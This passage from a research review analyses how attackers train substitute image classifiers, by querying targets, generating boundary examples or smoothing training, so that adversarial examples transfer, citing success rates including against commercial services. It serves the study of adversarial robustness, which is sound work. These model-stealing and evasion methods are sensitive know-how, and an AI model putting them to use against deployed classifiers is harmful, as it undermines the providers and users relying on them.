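The argument for boundary data fails when the substitute is wrong somewhere far from its own boundary. Suppose the target labels numbers "high" if they are above 0.5 or between 0.1 and 0.2. An attacker who starts at 0.5 and only queries near the substitute's threshold will never query the second region, though a few random queries would probably find it. Boundary queries can refine a substitute that is already roughly right, but the attacker first needs broader data to find all the regions.

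They also depend on keeping the substitute up to date. *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested CloudLeak, an earlier attack that makes all its adversarial examples in advance on a local model. The resulting substitutes were about as accurate, and about as easy to fool, as those trained on unaltered images. Li and colleagues' explanation is that these examples seldom fool the target, which therefore treats them as ordinary images. Jacobian-based augmentation, which makes new examples from the current substitute in each round, produced noticeably different models.

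Uncertainty alone is also a poor guide to choosing training data, as Orekondy and colleagues found with low-confidence photographs. An image can be near a boundary in a part of the input space that no attack will reach.

### Keeping boundary images realistic

DaST and the method of Wang and colleagues are both designed to make the classes more distinct. In *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2022) argue that this keeps the generated images away from the decision boundary, where they would show how the target model classifies images. They build on both methods with a generator that deals with this problem.

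Their generator has to satisfy four losses. A classification loss, the cross-entropy used in DaST, rewards images that the substitute assigns to the intended class k. A similarity loss then shrinks the lead of that class over its nearest rival. If sᵢ(x̂) is the substitute's raw score for class i, before conversion to a probability, then

L_sim = | average over images of ( maxᵢ≠ₖ sᵢ(x̂) − sₖ(x̂) ) |

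If an image intended as a truck scores 5 for "truck" and 3 for "car", its difference is −2, and the similarity loss, L_sim, pushes that towards 0. The classification loss pushes it away from 0, but more weakly. Sun and colleagues gave L_sim a weight of 2 and the classification loss a weight of 1.2. Narrowing the lead by one unit lowers the weighted similarity loss by 2 and raises the weighted classification loss by less than 1.2, so these two terms alone would push images up to the boundary.

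A generator could keep the first two losses low by making every truck look slightly like a car, but its images would then cover only one part of the decision boundary. The third loss, L_div, prevents this. For the images of each class in a batch, it totals the probability that the substitute gives to each of the other classes, and penalises the standard deviation of these totals. Suppose there are four classes, and the generator makes three images of the first. If each image leans towards a different one of the other classes, the totals after rescaling are 1, 1 and 1, and their standard deviation is 0. If all three lean towards the second class, the totals are 3, 0 and 0, and the standard deviation is about 1.4.

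The fourth loss comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from proxy data. Sun and colleagues used 4,000 proxy images whose classes barely overlapped with the target's. For the photographic datasets, these were pictures of places from Places365 or of birds from CUB-200. The generator has to make images that the discriminator classifies as proxy images, which keeps it from searching all of pixel space.

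The table gives the success rates of non-targeted PGD attacks. Sun and colleagues' method and Knockoff Nets had the same number of images from Places365.

| Target and access | Knockoff Nets | DaST | Wang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 VGG-16, probabilities | 22.04% | 32.45% | 42.31% | 77.54% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG-16, top label only | 16.86% | 19.34% | 26.92% | 75.00% |
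| Tiny ImageNet ResNet-50, probabilities | 13.86% | 28.81% | 34.28% | 62.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet ResNet-50, top label only | 8.46% | 16.28% | 28.31% | 60.98% |

Without access to the probabilities, this method did only about 2 points worse, compared with 15 points worse for Wang and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10. The theory predicts something like this, because the label changes from one image to the next close to a boundary, so an attacker who sees only labels still learns from each query. Far from a boundary, nearby images all have the same label and only their probabilities differ.

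The size of the lead is harder to interpret, because neither DaST nor Wang and colleagues' method had any real images. Sun and colleagues also probably copied the figures for both methods from Wang and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning them, since the figures match to the last digit. But the proxy images were not enough by themselves. Without L_sim and L_div, the rate on CIFAR-10 with probabilities was only 28.59%.

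Sun and colleagues also plot a "boundary loss", which they describe as the distance from the generated images to the decision boundary. Its median was lower for their images than for DaST's. It was also lower with proxy images from Places365 than with those from CUB-200, and attacks using Places365 did slightly better (77.54% against 75.51% on CIFAR-10). But they do not specify whether the boundary is the substitute's or the target's. L_sim uses only the substitute's scores, so it measures closeness to the substitute's boundary. If the plotted loss does the same, its low values confirm that the generator learned what L_sim rewards, but they do not show how close the images were to the target's boundary.

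### Searching along a path between two images

An attacker can find points near the target's own boundary by using more queries for each one. They take an image that the target assigns to one class, change it gradually into an image of another class, and note where the target's label switches. The last image before the switch and the first one after it lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Jalwana and colleagues tested two ways of making this change, which they call image blending.

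The simpler way is to average the pixels of two pictures with a random weight α:

x_blend = α x₁ + (1 − α) x₂

Jalwana and colleagues made 100,000 of these blends per class, had the target label them, and trained their two-class substitutes on the results. Attacks from these substitutes had an average fooling rate about 3.5% higher than the earlier attacks, which made no queries. The blends look like double exposures, and many are far from the boundary because α is random.

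The second way uses a separate network that Jalwana and colleagues had adversarially trained on their scraped photographs. They ran a targeted PGD attack on this robust network to push, for example, a picture of an aircraft carrier towards the class "trailer truck". Changes that fool a robust network tend to resemble real features of the other class, so the intermediate images look more natural than averages do. To find where the target's label switches, they started with a large perturbation and repeatedly halved the search range, as in the one-dimensional example. About six halvings usually produced two images with different labels whose perturbations differed in size by less than 5%.

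Using 10,000 samples per class from this search improved on the attack without queries by 5.1%, 1.6% more than simple blending did. Jalwana and colleagues describe this as a tenfold reduction in queries. The true reduction may be smaller, because each search submits several images to the target and yields only two close to the boundary.

These gains are modest for tens of thousands of queries, and closeness to the boundary may not have caused them. The baseline had no information from the target, so the target's labels on any relevant images might have helped as much. The two kinds of blend also differ in realism as well as in closeness. A proper test would compare images near the boundary with equally realistic images farther from it, using the same number of queries.

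Other recent work assumes that boundary queries are useful. In *CITED*, Shen, Seraj and colleagues (2026) propose a way for owners of networks that classify the nodes of a graph to prove that someone has copied their model. The proof compares the two models' outputs on inputs near the original's decision boundary. They expect a copy to match the original there because they assume, citing earlier papers, that attackers typically query near the boundary.

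### Uncertain examples

A model can classify a PGD example with high confidence even when the example is close to a decision boundary. Li and colleagues wanted queries with low-confidence predictions, so they used δ-uncertain examples, which they define as inputs whose highest and lowest class probabilities differ by at most δ. The attacker adds noise to a real image, then adjusts it within a perturbation budget until the substitute gives every class nearly the same probability. The attacker then queries the target for a label and trains the substitute on the labeled example.

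The goal was to copy an adversarially trained target, including its resistance to attack. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 target on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 starting images and label-only access. The last column is the substitute's accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

| Queries | Accuracy | Agreement with the target | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 74.12% | 81.58% | 1.92% |
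| Jacobian-based augmentation | 63.96% | 71.36% | 12.08% |
| Uncertain examples | 71.50% | 82.34% | 29.12% |

Uncertain examples raised the substitute's agreement with the target by less than a point over unaltered images, and Jacobian-based augmentation lowered it by 10 points. One would expect a clearer gain if boundary queries mainly helped the substitute put its boundary in the right place, although agreement on ordinary test images is an insensitive measure because few of them lie near a boundary. The large difference is in resistance to attack, and some of that may come from training on altered images, as in ordinary adversarial training.

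A more resistant substitute could still be useful to an attacker, since *RobustBlack* found that robust targets align better with robust substitutes. Li and colleagues report that adversarial examples made on either the target or its copy affect both similarly. But their main comparison of query types does not include transfer, so it is unclear whether querying with uncertain examples leads to better attacks than querying with unaltered images.

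*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) objects that uncertain examples lie only where many classes meet, and so miss the long stretches of boundary between pairs of classes. With ten classes, an image whose predicted probability is split evenly between "truck" and "car" lies exactly on the boundary between those two, but its highest probability is 0.5 and its lowest is 0, so it is not an uncertain example for any small δ. The paper instead proposes "high-entropy examples", which the attacker makes by maximising the entropy H of the substitute's prediction, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across classes.

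The two recipes are closer than the names suggest. Li and colleagues minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction p and the uniform distribution u. For K classes,

KL(p ‖ u) = log K − H(p)

so minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the entropy. An even split between two of ten classes has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, while the maximum is log 10, or about 2.30. Full optimisation would therefore carry high-entropy examples away from the two-class stretches and into the same junctions. They can trace more of the boundary only if the optimisation stops early or the perturbation budget holds them back. Sun and colleagues' similarity loss avoids the problem, because it compares the intended class with its nearest rival and ignores the rest.

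### Noise and detection

A search by halving relies on every answer, so if the target gives a single wrong label, the attacker continues in the wrong half and never returns. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured this effect on linear classifiers. At Amazon's prices, the queries needed to copy most of them cost $0.09 when the labels were accurate and $3.65 when the target randomly changed a small share of its answers. They also showed that a defence that changes answers depending on the input resisted the active-learning methods better, but that an attacker could get around it with ordinary passive learning.

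Boundary queries are also easier to recognise. The PRADA detector measures the distances between a user's queries in each class. These distances follow a bell curve for ordinary images, but usually not for sets of synthetic variations on the same images. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending against model copying, PRADA works against Jacobian-based augmentation but not against Knockoff Nets, whose queries are all real photographs. Li and colleagues found that PRADA identified every uncertain example after 6,180 queries, but failed when they first applied random augmentations to the images.

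## The case that smoothness and gradients matter more than a faithful copy

Matching the target's data, spreading queries widely and searching near the boundary are all ways to make the substitute a closer copy of the target. Some researchers doubt that the closest copy is the best source of attacks. The attack algorithm uses the substitute only for its gradients, so training data can affect transfer only through those gradients and how smoothly they change from one image to the next. An attacker can change both by training the substitute differently on the same data.

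### Mild and strong adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a substitute harder to fool, but in earlier experiments, substitutes trained this way on very small perturbations produced attacks that transferred better than those from ordinary substitutes. The advantage disappeared when the training perturbations were large. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, by Zhang and colleagues, explains this pattern as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment.

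They measured smoothness by how sharply the loss curves around an image. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels form a matrix, the Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue σ gives the curvature in the most curved direction. A low σ means that the gradient stays nearly constant as the image moves. Adversarial training lowers σ because it minimises the worst loss within some distance r of each training image, and that loss has two parts:

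max J(x + δ, y) = J(x, y) + [max J(x + δ, y) − J(x, y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

If x is a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero, and the part in brackets is about σr²/2. Training therefore penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of r.

Zhang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNette networks with a range of values of r. As r increased from small values, curvature dropped steeply while alignment with the targets fell only slowly. At larger values, the networks were already so smooth that raising r further smoothed them little, but alignment kept falling. Attack success therefore rose at first and then fell.

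The best value of r depended on the dataset and the attack's budget. With a budget of 8/255, adversarial training raised non-targeted success against a VGG-16 from 71.4% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.7% to 52.1% on ImageNette. It lowered success from 70.7% to 65.3% against a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255.

Zhang and colleagues base their explanation for the loss of alignment on the common belief that real photographs occupy only a thin region of pixel space, called the data manifold. Many adversarial examples lie off this manifold, and a larger r leaves more room for them. Strong adversarial training therefore shifts the substitute's training distribution away from the target's, as Mixup and CutMix do. This part of the explanation is a conjecture. A larger r may also make the network fit ordinary images less well, which could itself lower alignment.

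### What the formal result guarantees

The paper supports the trade-off with a version of the lower bound in *TRS*. Let A be the lowest gradient alignment at any image, and suppose that an attack of L2 length at most ε fools the substitute with probability at least 1 − α. For non-targeted attacks, the bound has the form

probability of transfer ≥ C − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_T)] · √(2 − 2A)

The number c_T depends on the target's loss and gradient, and the paper argues that it is small. C is larger when the attack fools the substitute more often, when either model makes fewer errors on clean images, and when the substitute is smoother. *TRS* describes smoothness with one constant for the whole input space. Zhang and colleagues instead use the highest curvature at the data. This value is never larger than that constant, and an attacker can estimate it from a sample of images.

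For real networks, the bound is probably below zero and so guarantees nothing. If c_T is close to 0 and the attack always fools the substitute, the subtracted term is √(2 − 2A), which exceeds 1 whenever A is below 0.5. The average alignment between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 was only 0.141, and A is a minimum, so it is lower still. The bound is therefore negative unless C is greater than 1. The theorem indicates which properties should help an attacker, but the evidence for the trade-off comes from the experiments.

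### Smoother substitutes from the same images

The most direct test changes the substitute's smoothness and leaves its images alone. Zhang and colleagues tried several training penalties. Input gradient regularisation adds the length of the loss gradient, ‖∇ₓJ‖, to the training loss. Jacobian regularisation does the same with the gradients of all the network's raw class scores. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) works on the weights θ instead of the pixels. It minimises the worst training loss L among all weights within a distance ρ of the current ones:

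minimise over θ: max L(θ′), with ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ

This steers training away from solutions that a small change in the weights would ruin. The table gives success rates against a VGG-16 target with an attack budget of 8/255.

| Substitute's training | CIFAR-10, non-targeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNette, non-targeted | ImageNette, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 32.7% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
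| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 22.5% |
| Input gradient regularisation | 93.2% | 62.8% | 62.5% | 33.6% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 91.3% | 69.6% | 68.5% | 41.4% |
| SAM | 94.1% | 65.7% | 58.7% | 28.1% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 96.6% | 77.6% | 76.6% | 50.0% |

The combined method more than doubled targeted success on CIFAR-10 and raised it almost fivefold on ImageNette, with no new images or queries. Smoothness does not account for all of this gain. On CIFAR-10, the input penalties made the substitutes much smoother than SAM did, but SAM usually gave better attacks. SAM's advantage seems to come from alignment. For the ResNet-18 and VGG-16 pair, SAM raised alignment from 0.141 to 0.196 and the combined method raised it to 0.219, while input gradient regularisation left it at 0.139.

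It is unclear why SAM improves alignment. Zhang and colleagues speculate that a SAM-trained network behaves somewhat like an average of many networks, so its gradients reflect what those networks have in common.

### Copying the target's augmentation

An attacker who knows how the target was trained can do worse by training the substitute the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 targets and ResNet-18 substitutes. When the target was trained with Mixup, a Mixup-trained substitute aligned with it more closely than an ordinary one did (0.160 against 0.038), but its non-targeted attacks succeeded less often (54.43% against 69.25%). Matching a target's CutMix training also lowered the success rate, from 79.49% to 54.57%.

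Better alignment at the original image was therefore not enough, probably because both methods mostly made the substitutes less smooth. The substitute trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation succeeded 94.49% of the time against the Mixup target, although its alignment was only 0.073.

Against strongly adversarially trained targets, however, a substitute trained in the same way as the target did best. Its attacks succeeded 69.56% of the time, compared with 47.11% for the substitute with SAM and Jacobian regularisation and 22.49% for an ordinary substitute.

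The strongest augmentations gave the smallest gaps between training and test accuracy, but also the attacks that transferred worst. This weakens the common assumption that substitutes that generalise better to new images produce attacks that generalise better to new models. On ImageNette, with a budget of 16/255, non-targeted success against a VGG-16 fell from 61.7% without augmentation to 19.3% with the strongest CutMix setting. Cutout reduced it only to 56.4% and left alignment on ImageNette roughly unchanged, perhaps because those substitutes were pretrained on ImageNet.

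### When to stop training

An attacker can also improve transfer by ending the substitute's training early. The usual explanation was that networks learn robust features before non-robust ones, so stopping early leaves a slightly more robust substitute. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon found evidence against this in *Going Further*. They trained ResNet-50 substitutes on two altered versions of CIFAR-10 by Ilyas and colleagues, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly non-robust features. If the usual explanation were right, a substitute that learns only non-robust features should produce attacks that transfer better the longer it trains. But with both versions, transfer peaked partway through training and then declined.

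The timing of the peak suggested a link to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In a standard CIFAR-10 run of 150 epochs (passes through the training data), Gubri and colleagues divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 50 and 100. Success against each of nine targets peaked between epochs 51 and 55. When they instead made a single cut at epoch 75, 100 or 125, a similar peak followed the cut. Success levelled off without a peak when they never cut the rate.

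Sharpness, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, fell abruptly after each cut, then gradually rose again as transfer declined. The researchers concluded that late training settles into narrow solutions specific to one network. To avoid these, they trained substitutes using SAM with an unusually large ρ. These substitutes needed no early stopping and beat the early-stopped ones by up to 47 percentage points, although their accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as with standard training.

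This supports the smoothness view, but the sharpness of the loss around the model's weights is different from its curvature around the input image. Zhang and colleagues found that methods that flatten the loss around the weights also smooth it around the image, but only slightly, and less reliably than a direct penalty does.

### Three later tests of robust substitutes

Three later studies used substitutes with full-strength defences rather than mild adversarial training, and their results seem contradictory at first.

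*RobustBlack* compared a robust and an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 as substitutes for attacking an undefended ResNet-50 and four robust targets. On average across the attacks, using robust substitutes lowered the success rate by 35.19 points on the undefended target and raised it by 6.42 points on the robust ones. These averages include attacks that combine several substitutes, for which the robust and ordinary groups differed in size, but the pattern also appears with a single substitute. For GHOST, an attack that randomly varies the substitute's internal connections, switching from the ordinary to the robust substitute lowered the success rate from 49.36% to 17.95% on the undefended ResNet-50 and raised it from 0.53% to 8.16% on a robust Swin-L.

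Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 163 target models. Their substitutes were the least robust, the median and the most robust of the published defended models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small architectures as substitutes, and attacked both versions of eight larger architectures. The table shows how many percentage points a robust substitute added to the attack's effect compared with an ordinary one. The figures from Fenaux and colleagues are for the median defended model.

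| | *RobustBlack* | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack budget | 4/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
| Images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Undefended targets | −35.19 | −50.58 | −25.05 | +6.30 |
| Defended targets | +6.42 | +6.46 | +2.52 | +34.93 |

The studies all found that robust substitutes are better against defended targets, but only Awad and colleagues found an advantage against undefended ones, and it was fairly small.

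Fenaux and colleagues also reported that a substitute's degree of robustness made little difference to transfer. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as substitutes against the other defended models. For all nine attacks, the correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten substitutes, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link. The test also included no undefended targets or ordinary substitutes, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that defended substitutes beat ordinary ones on defended targets.

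The attack budget is the most plausible reason for the disagreement over undefended targets. A robust network is designed to withstand small changes, so an attack with a small budget may fail to fool even the substitute, and then has little chance of fooling another model. Zhang and colleagues provide some direct evidence from attacks on three commercial classifiers using ImageNette substitutes. At 8/255, non-targeted attacks from a strongly adversarially trained substitute did worse than those from an ordinary one on all three classifiers. At 16/255, the budget that Awad and colleagues used, the attacks from the adversarially trained substitute did better on two and almost equally well on the third (53.4% against 53.8%).

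The choice of attack matters too. LGV, an attack that first trains the substitute further at a high learning rate, almost removed the disadvantage of robust substitutes on undefended targets. In *RobustBlack*, it succeeded 81.34% of the time from a robust substitute and 87.39% from an ordinary one. Both *RobustBlack* and Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training may undo some of the substitute's robustness. Awad and colleagues used MIG, which averages gradients over copies of the image ranging from nearly black to the original. MIG may work better with a robust substitute than the attacks in the other two studies do.

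The effect of training strength is harder to assess. If the trade-off is right, mildly trained substitutes should do best on undefended targets. But among the defended CIFAR-10 substitutes of Fenaux and colleagues, the least robust did worst on those targets. Its attacks cut accuracy by 14.72 points, compared with 22.23 for the most robust and 71.43 for ordinary substitutes. The defended substitutes came from different research groups, though, and differed in much more than training strength.

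The comparison by Awad and colleagues has a similar weakness. They adversarially trained their own robust substitutes but downloaded pretrained networks for the ordinary ones. If the downloaded networks were trained on heavily augmented images, that alone could have made them poor substitutes. Settling the question would require one set of substitutes, trained at several strengths and attacked at several budgets.

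An attacker often doesn't know whether the target has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker chooses a substitute and the defender chooses whether to defend. For one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet, the attacker's best strategy was to use a defended substitute about 95% of the time, because a sensible defender would usually defend.

### Whether a more accurate copy attacks better

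The easiest way to test whether fidelity matters less than gradients is to compare a substitute's accuracy with the success of its attacks. Among Papernot and colleagues' traffic-sign substitutes, a less accurate one produced attacks that worked at least as well. Zhou and colleagues' DaST is a more extreme case. With access to the target's probabilities, it produced a CIFAR-10 substitute that classified only 25.15% of test images correctly. In six of eight tests, that substitute's attacks still did better than those from a normally trained ResNet-50, which had learned from the target's own training set.

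Some of those wins are doubtful. In non-targeted attacks with BIM, DaST led by half a point (59.71% against 59.18%), but its average perturbation was 17% larger. The C&W results are more convincing, because DaST won both the non-targeted attacks (13.52% against 9.76%) and the targeted ones (26.53% against 23.15%) with slightly smaller perturbations. The label-only version of DaST, with 20.35% accuracy, beat the normal substitute in only one of the eight tests. An inaccurate substitute can thus match an accurate one, but the CIFAR-10 evidence for this comes from a single substitute.

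Zhang and colleagues compared two accurate versions of one vision transformer, a newer type of image network. The standard version used pretraining on a large dataset and strong augmentation, and it scored 84.5% on ImageNet. The other version was trained from scratch with SAM and scored 80.2%. Attacks from the less accurate version did better against all six targets, by 11 to 32 points.

A substitute's attack success can fall during training even as its accuracy rises. Shi and colleagues saved their CIFAR-10 substitute every five epochs during its first stage of training, on diffusion images labelled with the class names in the prompts. Attack success peaked by about the fifth epoch and then gradually fell, while test accuracy kept rising, so they recommend stopping early. Gubri and colleagues' learning-rate explanation doesn't obviously apply, because Shi and colleagues lowered the rate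 gradually, without sudden cuts.

When the same substitute then trained on the target's labels, its accuracy and attack success both rose with the number of queries. The substitute may have learned about diffusion images in general from longer training on the prompts' labels, and about the target from the queries. Both kinds of training improved its accuracy, but perhaps only the queries gave the attacker information that is also reflected in the target's gradients.

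In DaST's test on the Azure tutorial model, the more accurate copy also gave better attacks. The label-only substitute reached 90.75% accuracy on MNIST, against 79.35% for the one trained on probabilities. The label-only substitute's attacks were better in all six tests, by as much as 21 points in targeted attacks with BIM (71.15% against 50.21%). Zhou and colleagues think the substitute trained on probabilities overfitted because the Azure model was very simple. On their own MNIST and CIFAR-10 targets, the more accurate DaST substitute also gave better attacks in 15 of 16 comparisons, although there it had the advantage of being trained on probabilities.

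### Accuracy, agreement and alignment

Some of these results look contradictory because test accuracy measures fidelity only indirectly. It compares the substitute with the correct labels, whereas agreement compares it with the target's answers. The Azure model was only 91.93% accurate, so its two DaST substitutes could have had quite different levels of agreement with it. Agreement is lowest if the models' errors never overlap, when it equals the sum of the two accuracies minus 100%. It is highest if their correct answers overlap as much as possible and they make the same mistakes wherever both are wrong, when it equals 100% minus the difference between the accuracies. Agreement was therefore between 82.7% and 98.8% for the more accurate substitute and between 71.3% and 87.4% for the other. The ranges overlap, so the less accurate substitute could have been the more faithful one.

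Zhou and colleagues also used a third network, trained normally on MNIST, to attack the Azure model. It did worse than both DaST substitutes in all six tests. For non-targeted BIM, its success rate was 66.25%, compared with 96.42% and 98.35% for the substitutes. Training on correct labels doesn't teach a network to reproduce the Azure model's mistakes, so low agreement with that model might explain the weaker attacks. This is a guess, because the paper reports only accuracy.

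Agreement does not determine gradient alignment. In the earlier linear example, the two models agreed on every training input, but the cosine between their gradients was only 0.6. A substitute could also mislabel many images and still give the best direction for every attack, because adding a constant to a linear classifier's score shifts its boundary without changing the direction of its gradient. This may explain how a substitute with 25% accuracy produced useful attacks, but confirming it would require measuring the substitute's gradients.

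Zhang and colleagues come closest to a full comparison, because they measured accuracy, smoothness and alignment on the same substitutes. Across eight combinations of dataset and target, covering two datasets, and three attack budgets, the correlation with attack success ranged from −0.26 to 0.29 for accuracy, from 0.41 to 0.77 for smoothness, and from 0.59 to 0.92 for alignment. Smoothness and alignment together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variance in success.

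The relative importance of alignment and smoothness depended on the perturbation budget. Against a CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121, raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered the correlation for alignment from 0.875 to 0.585 and raised the correlation for smoothness from 0.418 to 0.701. This fits the first-order approximation, which holds for longer steps only if the loss has little curvature.

The weak correlation with accuracy should be interpreted more cautiously. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept accuracy high, and all their regularised substitutes scored above 90%, so accuracy varied too little to explain much of the variation in success. The result shows that an extra point or two of accuracy is a poor guide to choosing among good substitutes, but not that a substitute with 60% accuracy would do as well as one with 95%. The comparison also omits agreement, while Li and colleagues' main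 comparison of query types included agreement but not transfer.

### Directions the data never revealed

Researchers who put the data first can reply that a substitute can be smooth without showing where the target is weak. In the linear example, where every training input had the form (a, 0), the substitute's score has no curvature, yet the attack points 53 degrees away from the best direction. Penalising the gradient would shrink the substitute's first weight and leave the second at zero, so the attack's direction would not change.

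The CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues do not answer this objection, because the substitutes and targets trained on the same images. The data already contained the patterns the target had learned, and better training helped the substitute use them. The early-stopping experiments on standard CIFAR-10 have the same limit, and so does Demontis and colleagues' finding that well-regularised substitutes need only a small sample from the right source. The explanation for poor alignment even partly supports the objection, since it attributes the problem to training data that has moved away from the target's.

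The attacks on commercial classifiers are a better test, because the researchers did not control those targets' training data. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, combining SAM with input gradient regularisation raised non-targeted success from 52.2% to 93.4% on Alibaba's classifier, from 53.8% to 63.8% on Baidu's and from 13.4% to 28.4% on Amazon's. Training a smoother substitute therefore helps even without the target's own images, though much more against some targets than others. Most attacks on Amazon's classifier still failed, which could be due to patterns missing from the substitute's data or to differences between the two models' architectures or lists of classes.

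## Real or generated data, and classes kept apart or drawn together

In tests by Wang and colleagues, substitutes trained on generated images produced much better attacks than substitutes trained on the target's own training set. This is the most direct challenge to the view that attacks transfer better when the substitute's data resembles the target's, since no data resembles the target's more closely than its own training set. How convincing the result is depends on how good the substitutes trained on the target's own images were.

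Researchers also disagree about what the generated images should look like. Wang and colleagues trained their generator to keep the classes apart, while Sun and colleagues trained theirs to bring the classes together, and both reported large gains.

### Generated images against the target's own

The table shows how often PGD attacks from Wang and colleagues' VGG-13 substitutes fooled a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

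| Substitute's data | Probabilities, non-targeted | Probabilities, targeted | Top label only, non-targeted | Top label only, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's training images | 23.15% | 10.35% | 10.43% | 10.24% |
| ImageNet | 22.94% | 10.28% | 12.73% | 12.22% |
| Generated images | 42.31% | 29.89% | 26.92% | 18.67% |

The generated images also worked better than real ones against the other eight targets, for both goals and both kinds of access. Wang and colleagues accept that a substitute trained on real images may classify more accurately, but they think it learns less about the target.

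The generated images may have done better simply because they came with many more of the target's outputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, whereas a generator can supply new ones for as long as training lasts. The number that Wang and colleagues used is unknown, but Zhou and colleagues sent the Azure digit classifier 33 to 333 times as many queries as MNIST has training images, which gives an idea of the scale.

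The method's boundary examples explain little of the gap between generated and real training images. Against a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-100, non-targeted attacks succeeded 31.27% of the time when the substitute was trained on generated images without boundary examples, compared with 14.47% when it was trained on the target's own training images.

Some other results in the same tests are hard to believe. Jacobian-based augmentation, which expands a small set of real images, beat the full training set on all nine targets. Photographs from ImageNet beat MNIST's own digits against two of the three digit classifiers in non-targeted attacks. Both results could be evidence in favor of broad data, but they could also arise if the substitutes trained on the target's images were unusually poor.

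### Whether the baseline is too weak

Wang and colleagues do not say where the labels for the training images came from. The target probably supplied them, because this substitute's non-targeted success rate fell from 23.15% to 10.43% when the target returned only labels. If the labels had come with the dataset, the attacker's access to the target would have made no difference to this substitute.

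A network usually classifies nearly all of its own training images correctly, however, so its top labels for them nearly match the dataset's. The baseline in the label-only test should therefore amount to one normally trained network attacking another that learned from the same data. Other researchers have often measured this kind of transfer. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) reports results for ordinary PGD as a baseline for its own attack. *The Scissors Effect* includes results for MI-FGSM, a version of BIM that adds momentum by accumulating gradients from earlier steps. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 at budgets of about 8/255, with every substitute trained on the same dataset as its target.

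| Study | Substitute → target | Attack | Non-targeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, probabilities | VGG-13 → VGG-16 | PGD | 23.15% | 10.35% |
| Wang and colleagues, top label only | VGG-13 → VGG-16 | PGD | 10.43% | 10.24% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | PGD | 35.40% | 10.46% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | BIM | 59.18% | 17.43% |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-18 → VGG-19 | PGD | 59.00% | 25.34% |
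| Guo and colleagues | VGG-19 → five other networks | PGD | 60.98% | 37.88% |
| *The Scissors Effect* | ResNet-18 → VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 | MI-FGSM | 83.9% | not given |

The budget (ε) for Zhou and colleagues is an estimate. FGSM changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to ε, and their perturbations had an average length of 1.54, so ε was at least 1.54/√3072, or about 7/255. The 83.9% in *The Scissors Effect* includes images that the targets already misclassified, but the targets were 93.8% to 95.4% accurate, so these images account for at most about 6 points. The ordinary CIFAR-10 substitutes in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* fell within the range of the last three rows.

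By these standards, Wang and colleagues' baseline looks very weak. It is low even for ImageNet, where transfer is usually harder and Guo and colleagues' PGD attacks from a ResNet-50 averaged 29.92% at 8/255. A VGG-13 should also be a good substitute for a VGG-16. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, found that non-targeted BIM attacks almost always transferred between networks of different depths in the same family, including VGG.

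Transfer rates between normally trained networks can be low. Adversarial examples from Guo and colleagues' ResNet-18 fooled a 272-layer PyramidNet only 21.60% of the time, but that target was trained on heavily augmented images with strong regularisation. If Wang and colleagues' VGG-16 was trained similarly, the baseline would be less surprising.

A badly tuned attack could also explain the 23.15% result. In Zhou and colleagues' test, PGD did 24 points worse than the very similar BIM, with perturbations of almost the same size. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues' baseline fooled a VGG-16 more often in targeted attacks (40.27%) than in non-targeted ones (29.25%), though the attacker could have raised the non-targeted rate by reusing the targeted examples. But a weak attack would have lowered the results for generated images too. Sun and colleagues, who followed most of the same protocol, reached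 77.54% with a VGG-13 substitute, so the attack cannot fully explain the 23.15%.

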